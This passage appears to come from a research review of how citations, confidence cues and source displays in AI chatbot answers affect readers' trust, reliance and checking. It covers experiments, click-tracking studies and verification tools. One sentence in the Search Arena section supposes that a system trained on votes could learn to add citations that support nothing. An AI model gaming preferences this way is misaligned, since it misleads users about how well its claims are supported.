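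Another group saw the answers with coloured highlighting instead of links. Green meant a search had found similar content, and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than links produced. Trust was even lower when an answer had only orange highlighting.

Lower trust may have been the right response, since the researchers had used orange to mark claims that other evidence online contradicted. But people rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether the colours helped readers doubt the orange claims while still trusting the green ones, as intended.

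Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared right and wrong answers. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, but participants couldn't open them. Participants didn't trust these answers significantly more or less than answers with no icons or other cues.

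The wrong answers had serious mistakes, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Even so, before people learned which answers were right, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average, and that of right answers at 3.78.

One version combined the icons with a sentence about whether sources agreed, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Others gave the chatbot's confidence as a label or percentage. Across versions, high-confidence messages made answers seem about 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence messages did, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether the answer was right. The cues could hardly have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had attached high and low confidence to both alike, and people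 saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't investigate.

When people learned whether the answer was right, their trust no longer differed between the cues. It then depended far more on the answer's correctness than on anything shown beneath the answer.

### Votes between two answers

Search Arena is a public website where people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from March to May 2025. Their model estimates how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning:

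chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βd))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, d is the difference in some feature on a standardised scale, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two systems are equally strong and one answer is one unit higher on the citation scale, its chance of winning is about 55% instead of 50%.

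Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The β was 0.29 for the number of citations that supported the text and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the text had no clear effect, though the sample could have been too small to detect one.

If voters could tell good citations from bad ones, supporting citations should have correlated with winning much more strongly than irrelevant ones, but they didn't. The votes don't show which answers were right, so they can't show whether citations are a good cue to accuracy.

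Irrelevant citations may not be what won these votes, because a system that reads more pages may write a better answer and also cite more of those pages, including some that don't fit. One version of Perplexity's sonar-pro model that took in more search material won 63.9% of its comparisons on average, compared with 57.6% for a version that took in less. Longer answers also won more often. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Only an experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers could show their effect. Some of the citations labeled irrelevant were also close to the subject and supported a claim, though only by a stretch.

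Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media also tended to do slightly better with voters, and those that cited Wikipedia slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for recent news. This preference doesn't show that people favour unreliable sources, since a voter could reasonably reject a Wikipedia citation for yesterday's football result.

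Miroyan and colleagues suggest that developers could use votes like these to train models that imitate people's preferences, perhaps combined with objective measures such as whether citations support the text. Without those measures, a system trained to win votes might learn to add citations even when they support nothing.

### Acting on a wrong answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used AI answers. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, people saw a response from a made-up AI system called Theta before answering.

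Theta was right half the time, but people weren't told this. Half of its responses had an explanation, and half had three sources that people could open. Each person saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. The researchers asked people not to search the web themselves.

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
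|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

*How often people gave the same answer as Theta, from Kim and colleagues. The difference is in percentage points.*

When shown only an answer, people agreed with Theta more often if it was wrong than if it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot group answered correctly.

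When an answer had no explanation, adding sources raised readers' agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong answers by 10.0, a combined benefit of 16.2 points. The rise for right answers wasn't statistically clear by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. When an answer had an explanation, the benefit of adding sources was smaller, at 7.6 points.

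Explanations alone had a benefit of 6.4 points, but they also raised agreement with wrong answers. A cue can therefore pass the test and still lead people to accept more errors. Whether an explanation is worth adding despite those errors depends on how often the system is right. With Theta right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they saw sources without an explanation, and 51.5% when they saw both. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 69.2% and 74.2%.

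More than two thirds of people still accepted Theta's wrong answer when it came with sources and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own answers to these questions rose with sources, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that increase may have come from people who used the sources to reject Theta's answer and had good reason to feel confident. But sources also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when Theta was wrong. The share who wrote one fell from 65.3% to 47.1%.

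Most people never opened a source, and in about three quarters of the cases with sources, none were opened. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none and 19.5% when there were no sources to open. Those who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer in the other 63% of cases. People chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

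Twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it had no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". But right and wrong answers lacked sources equally often in this experiment, so missing sources did not indicate an error. They may not be a good indicator of quality in real products either. In the audit of Google's health answers described earlier, overviews without citations scored about as well for medical quality as those with them.

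### Whether checking lowers trust or doubt leads to checking

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. The researchers had predicted this based on the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust partly as a willingness not to monitor someone. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. On this view, people checked the citations because they already doubted the answer.

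Checking could also have lowered their trust. Someone who hovered over the number and saw an unfamiliar or irrelevant address might have given a lower rating. People could check before rating the answer, and the researchers had no earlier rating to compare, so the correlation fits both explanations.

Ding and colleagues found that after people checked a citation, their ratings of later answers didn't change significantly, even when the citation was random. This is evidence against a lasting loss of trust in the chatbot, but trust in the answer they checked could still have fallen.

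Kim and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. People rated Theta's justification for its answer lower when they had opened a source. The gap was 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and 0.79 when it was wrong. If the only cause were that doubters opened more sources, and their doubts were unrelated to whether Theta was right, the two gaps should have been about the same. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that some people lowered their ratings because of what they read.

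A better experiment would ask people to rate their trust in an answer, have a random half of them open the source, and then ask everyone to rate their trust again. The first rating would show who doubted the answer from the start, and the change between ratings would show how checking the source affected trust.

### How trust can rise while fewer people accept errors

Findings on trust and reliance seem to conflict mostly because studies measure different things. A reader can feel slightly better about answers with links in general and still reject a particular answer after opening a link. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a single experiment. Sources made people more confident and led them to rate wrong answers as better justified, but also made them less likely to accept those answers.

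Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks. Those in Li and Aral's experiment rated an answer about a broad subject such as immigration, which they could do from a general impression. Those in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to choose between two answers, and a single figure on a linked page could show which was correct.

Opening a source helps only if the source gives the reader a reason to reject the error. Kim and colleagues got their sources by asking Perplexity to explain why the wrong answer was correct. The sources were real pages about the right subject and tended to be accurate, so they often contradicted Theta. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because the sources contradicted it.

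A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that, among people who don't open it, a citation makes a wrong answer five percentage points more likely to be accepted, and that among people who do, it makes the answer 30 points less likely to be accepted because the page contradicts it. If c is the share of people who open the page, the two effects cancel out when:

30c = 5(1 − c), so c = 1/7, or about 14%

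In this invented case, citations reduce errors if more than one reader in seven opens the cited page, and increase them if fewer do. But if the page repeats the mistake, as the haulage directories did with the old weight limit, opening it won't make readers less likely to accept the mistake.

The unopened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't seem to do this kind of harm. People who opened none of them accepted wrong answers in 75.8% of cases, slightly less often than when Theta showed no sources (80.5%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the links may have encouraged them to think harder. But they might have behaved differently with broken or irrelevant sources, and the researchers warn that poor sources could make answers look more trustworthy than they are.

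Readers' existing beliefs may also affect how much they trust a cited answer. Ding and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to answers about politics, and suggest that people may ask political questions in ways that fit their own views. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) examines citations together with confirmation bias, the tendency to trust information that fits what one already believes. If this bias is strong, a citation might increase trust mainly when readers already agree with the answer. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this issue by asking about facts on which few people have strong views, such as the water content of lungs and skin.

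### Long use, expert readers and high stakes

All the controlled experiments were short. Warren and colleagues showed each person one screenshot, and the other experiments showed each person eight to ten answers in about 15 minutes. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may learn that its links are usually good and stop opening them, or find several bad ones and stop trusting them. Attention faded even within Li and Aral's experiment, where people with links spent longer than the other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank.

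Theta gave no feedback either, so people couldn't learn how often it was wrong. Cues lost their effect after Warren and colleagues revealed the right answer, which suggests that experience could matter more than citations. But people often never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right, so they can't learn from the errors they miss.

Most participants in these experiments were from the general public, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people couldn't answer. A pharmacist may reject a dose that is five times too high without looking at the citation, but an expert may also accept a sentence too quickly after recognising a respected journal in the link. Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree, but general education is a poor predictor of how a pharmacist would judge a claim about a drug.

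Mistakes also had few consequences for the participants. Kim and colleagues paid everyone in their final sample the same $3.75, and nobody in Warren and colleagues' experiment was going to take the drug. A patient about to take it might check every source, or might be too ill or worried to check any.

How often people open sources can depend heavily on the setting, even when the stakes are low. Before their main experiment, which ran online, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people over video calls as they thought aloud and answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant was asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. People opened sources 63.8% of the time in these sessions, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

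## Whether readers check, and what makes checking easier

Participants in Kim and colleagues' online experiment opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. People open sources much less often in everyday searches.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview. People clicked a link inside the overview on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

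Pew couldn't see the overviews people saw in March, so it reran the searches in April and counted a click if the next page a person had visited was one of the first three links in the new overview. This method missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that Google had since replaced. It also counted some clicks on ordinary results, because any click on a link that appeared in both places was counted as an overview click. The true click rate could be twice what Pew measured and would still be very low.

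According to PPC Land, Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for each person's habits and the length and wording of the searches. People were still less likely to click a search result when an overview appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. The reanalysis can't establish whether the panel's searches resemble Google's traffic as a whole, and it doesn't show that the overviews caused the difference.

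An experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned 1,065 US Chrome users to groups. For two weeks, a browser extension hid the overviews from one group and left another group's searches unchanged. On searches that would normally bring up an overview, people averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search if they could see it and 0.61 if they couldn't. The first figure includes any clicks on the overview's own links, so those links fell far short of replacing the clicks lost from the rest of the page. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, and over 95% of people in each either noticed no change or weren't sure. A later summary, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by the same researchers, adds that people who clicked stayed on the websites for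 about as long in both groups.

People leave ChatGPT for other websites even less often than they leave Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The ChatGPT figure was higher when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website. The 5.4% figure underestimates how often people open a citation when there is one, because many of the conversations involved no web search and so had no citations to click.

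All these figures predate May 2026, when Google announced it would put more links right beside the relevant text, so they may not describe the new layout.

A click is also an imperfect sign of checking. Someone may open a cited page to buy something, or check an answer by reading a different page. Someone who clicks nothing may have found the answer anyway, which search companies call "good abandonment". Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, tried to identify successful searches at Microsoft from people's behaviour. On searches without a click, their measure had a balanced accuracy of 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. Even a perfect measure of this kind wouldn't show whether the answer was true, because a reader can be satisfied with a false one.

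### When a check is worth the time

Most checks find nothing wrong, so a reader who weighs the time against the benefit will often skip them. A check is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's cited sentences are wrong, that opening the source reveals half of those errors, and that it takes a minute to open the page and find the passage. A check then catches an error one time in 40, so checking saves time on average only if an error would waste more than 40 minutes of the reader's time. Someone merely curious about when the Tarrow Bridge opened loses almost nothing by being wrong and can reasonably skip the check. A lorry driver who would lose two hours if turned back at the bridge should check, because the minute it takes would save three minutes on average.

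If the passage opens beside the sentence and takes five seconds to read, the same check is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 200 seconds. Faster checking therefore matters most for the many ordinary questions where a mistake would be annoying but not disastrous.

These numbers are invented, and readers don't know the real ones either. Someone who has never caught a chatbot in a mistake may think errors are rarer than they are, especially if they have never looked for any. An error may also harm someone other than the person who skipped the check, such as a client who receives the report. At one minute per citation, a research report with 60 citations would take an hour to check, which may be longer than the reader planned to spend on it.

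Making the check faster does not improve the second term in the formula, because readers cannot detect a mistake by checking it against a page that repeats it.

### Quotations are quicker to check

The wording of an answer affects how long it takes to check. For *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 480 questions in several styles:

- Quoted: word-for-word quotations, joined by as few other words as possible.
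- Paraphrased: the same information in new words, with nothing left out.
- Condensed: a shorter version that can leave things out and draw conclusions but can't add new claims.
- Freely written: a version that can also add information from outside the sources.

In another version, GPT-4 wrote its answers without sources, and software looked for citations afterwards. The queries included Google searches, medical questions, questions that needed facts from several pages, and requests to explain something to a third-grader.

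Thirty-one paid annotators judged whether the cited sources supported everything in each sentence, while a timer ran. Some people read faster than others, so the researchers divided each time by the same person's average for quoted sentences:

relative time to verify = time for the sentence / that person's average time for a quoted sentence

Annotators took over 40% longer to check paraphrased sentences than quoted ones, and about three times as long to check sentences written freely with citations added afterwards. They could trust that a quotation's words matched the source, so they only had to make sure the answer hadn't taken them out of context. For every other style, they also had to work out whether the new words meant the same thing as the source.

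Bad citations take longer to judge, but they don't explain the whole difference, because checking time also rose among sentences that the sources fully supported. The number of citations probably matters too, since sentences with citations added afterwards averaged 3.14 citations, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences. But Google's Gemini, which the study also tested, gave only one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer to check than the condensed ones.

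| Style | Words per answer | Sentences with full support | Unsupported sentences that had no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 68% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 29% |
| Condensed | 33 | 85% | 20% |
| Freely written | 38 | 76% | 42% |
| Freely written, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% | 68% |

*Length and support by style of answer. The percentages for full support come from counts in Worledge and colleagues.*

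Condensed answers were much shorter than quoted ones, but annotators took about as long, or longer, to check them in full.

People found the quoted answers less useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts about the films and their directors without answering the question, while the condensed answer was "No", with a one-sentence explanation. Another answer, about the Episcopal Church and intended for third-graders, quoted the phrase "bicameral General Convention".

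Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness rose by over 200% between plain search extracts and freely written answers with citations added afterwards. This figure is hard to interpret, because the annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, on which an average can't rise by more than 200%. In general, though, the more freely the model wrote, the more people liked the answer and the longer they took to check it.

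Worledge and colleagues suggest matching the style to the task. Quotations suit a lawyer searching case documents to write their own argument. Free writing suits brainstorming, where a mistake does little harm. Simplifying a patient's medical records is harder, because the patient needs plain language and an error could be dangerous. A system could also mix styles in one answer, for example by quoting a drug's dose from its leaflet and explaining the rest in simpler words.

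The study probably underestimates how long ordinary readers would need. The annotators saw the relevant part of each source beside the sentence, with the cited words highlighted, so they never had to open a page and search it. They were also paid to check. The researchers measured only how fast the annotators checked, and didn't test whether faster checking helped anyone catch a false statement, though it should.

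### Opening the evidence in place

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, describe a way to bring the evidence to the reader in small steps. Their prototype works with answers to scientific questions:

1. The reader clicks a cited sentence, and the software splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, coloured bars show how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict it.
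3. The reader opens the list of excerpts and chooses one.
4. The paper opens in a side panel at that passage, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
5. If the passage relies on other papers, the reader can open excerpts from those too.

The bars cover every paper cited in the answer, because the researchers often found useful evidence in papers cited for other sentences. The bars also distinguish papers that report their own evidence from papers that only cite someone else's, which can help a reader notice when several citations share one origin.

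The researchers tested the prototype with 15 doctoral, medical and master's students, nearly all of whom had read more than 20 scientific papers. Each student spent ten minutes examining one claim with the prototype and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to the relevant passages. One claim was about whether recommendation algorithms change people's preferences, and the other about whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence, and an outside PhD student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool had been used.

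The rewritten claims earned an average grade of 4.00 after the prototype and 2.87 after ChatDOC. Their evidence was also more specific (3.80 against 2.40), and they were more often correct (4.13 against 3.07). The amount of evidence didn't clearly differ. Students opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times with the prototype, and opened a median of two papers with ChatDOC. One student said the chatbot's answers had "funneled me into agreement".

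Reading a paper can still take far longer than the minute used in the earlier calculation. One student using ChatDOC spent six and a half of the ten minutes reading the results section of a single paper.

In a memory test, students correctly identified 51.3% of the evidence after using the prototype and 17.3% after using ChatDOC. The comparison was uneven because Kambhamettu and colleagues picked the test items from the prototype's own list of excerpts. The grades are better evidence, though they come from one grader, two claims and 15 experienced readers. Readers had ten minutes with each tool and learned more with the prototype, but the study doesn't show whether they could have checked the claim faster. The researchers also tested all the features together, so the results can't show which of them helped.

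The prototype isn't ready for everyday use. It runs too slowly for existing search products, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. They could get only 74.5% of the sources that the cited papers relied on. The prototype also covers only the papers the answer cited and the sources behind them, so if the answer left out a conflicting study, the bars probably won't show it.

### What each display saves and what it can hide

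Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about the Tarrow Bridge in one paragraph and puts three citations at the end. A reader who doubts one claim may have to open all three pages. If each sentence has its own citation, one page is usually enough. But the extra citations clutter the paragraph, and some sentences will still need several because they combine facts from different pages. A citation after every sentence also makes each source look like an exact match for its sentence, even if the software only picked the closest page it could find.

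A link to an exact passage saves the reader from searching the page, but it can hide the context. One of the quoted answers in Worledge and colleagues' study was about the minerals in lithium batteries. It described how to extract lithium metal, then quoted Wikipedia, "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production." In the article, "these uses" included glass, ceramics, grease and steelmaking as well as batteries, but in the answer the phrase seemed to refer to the extraction process. A reader who saw only the highlighted sentence would have found that it matched the quotation exactly, and would have needed the sentence before it to see the mistake. Showing a few sentences on either side takes a little space and would let readers catch many errors of this kind.

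Labels such as "supports" and "contradicts" let readers decide which sources to open first. With the prototype, seven of the 15 students chose to look at contradicting evidence. But someone who reads the label instead of the passage depends on the software being right. A PhD student who reviewed all 113 excerpts from the study agreed with the software on about three quarters of those labelled as supporting. Most of the rest were on the right topic but contained no specific evidence. The contradicting labels were all correct. The software was worse at recognising original evidence, since only 36.4% of the excerpts it labelled as direct support contained original data or results.

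Marking sentences that have no citation takes almost no computing power, since the software needs only to recognise which sentences make factual claims. It would have flagged most of the unsupported sentences in Gemini's answers, because 84% of them had no citation. It would have helped much less with the condensed answers, where 80% of the unsupported sentences did have a citation, usually one that supported part of the sentence, like the original citation about the Tarrow Bridge. A reader who sees a mark on some sentences might also assume that the unmarked ones are fine. The easiest way for a company to reduce the number of marks on its answers would be to attach weak citations to the sentences that had none.

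Software can also check the citations before the reader sees the answer, then remove or rewrite the sentences that fail. This is the only one of these designs that helps people who never click. It adds some delay and takes more computing power, though a simple check, such as Google Cloud's, can take less than half a second.

Removing a sentence can leave a gap that nobody notices. If a chatbot lists five side effects of a drug and the checker deletes one because its citation is poor, the patient sees a list of four, even though the fifth may be real. Showing the sentence with a warning takes more of the reader's attention, but it lets the patient ask a pharmacist about the side effect.

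### Whether automatic checks only move the trust

A reader who can't tell whether a chatbot is right usually can't tell whether an automatic checker is right either. On this view, people who rely on automatic checking are only trusting a second model in place of the first. The two models may also make the same mistakes, particularly if the same company trained both.

An automated checker has an easier job than the chatbot because it only has to compare a sentence with a passage, while the chatbot has to find information, choose what matters and write an answer. People can measure how well the checker does this by labelling a sample themselves. If the product shows the passage, a reader who doubts a particular result can also repeat the comparison.

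An imperfect checker can also find many more errors than readers who rarely look. Suppose that 20 out of 100 cited sentences lack support, and that the checker removes 16 of those but also removes 8 of the 80 supported ones. Of the 76 sentences left, four lack support. A reader who opened one citation in ten and judged each one correctly would find, on average, only two of the original 20.

The checker reduces the share of unsupported sentences from one in five to about one in 19, but it also removes eight good sentences. The remaining errors are harder to find, because the checker missed them and readers now have less reason to look for them. It may then be sensible for most readers to skip checking the answer themselves, but a company that advertises "verified" answers could lead people to do so even when the stakes are high.

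This reply holds only if the company knows the checker's error rates, and Goo and colleagues found that those rates can change sharply with the material. A rate measured on encyclopedia questions is weak evidence of the rate on legal or medical answers. The company would need to test the checker on the kinds of answers its own users receive, and test it again whenever either model changes.

Even a perfect checker would have passed the wrong weight limit for the lorry driver, because all three cited directories gave it.
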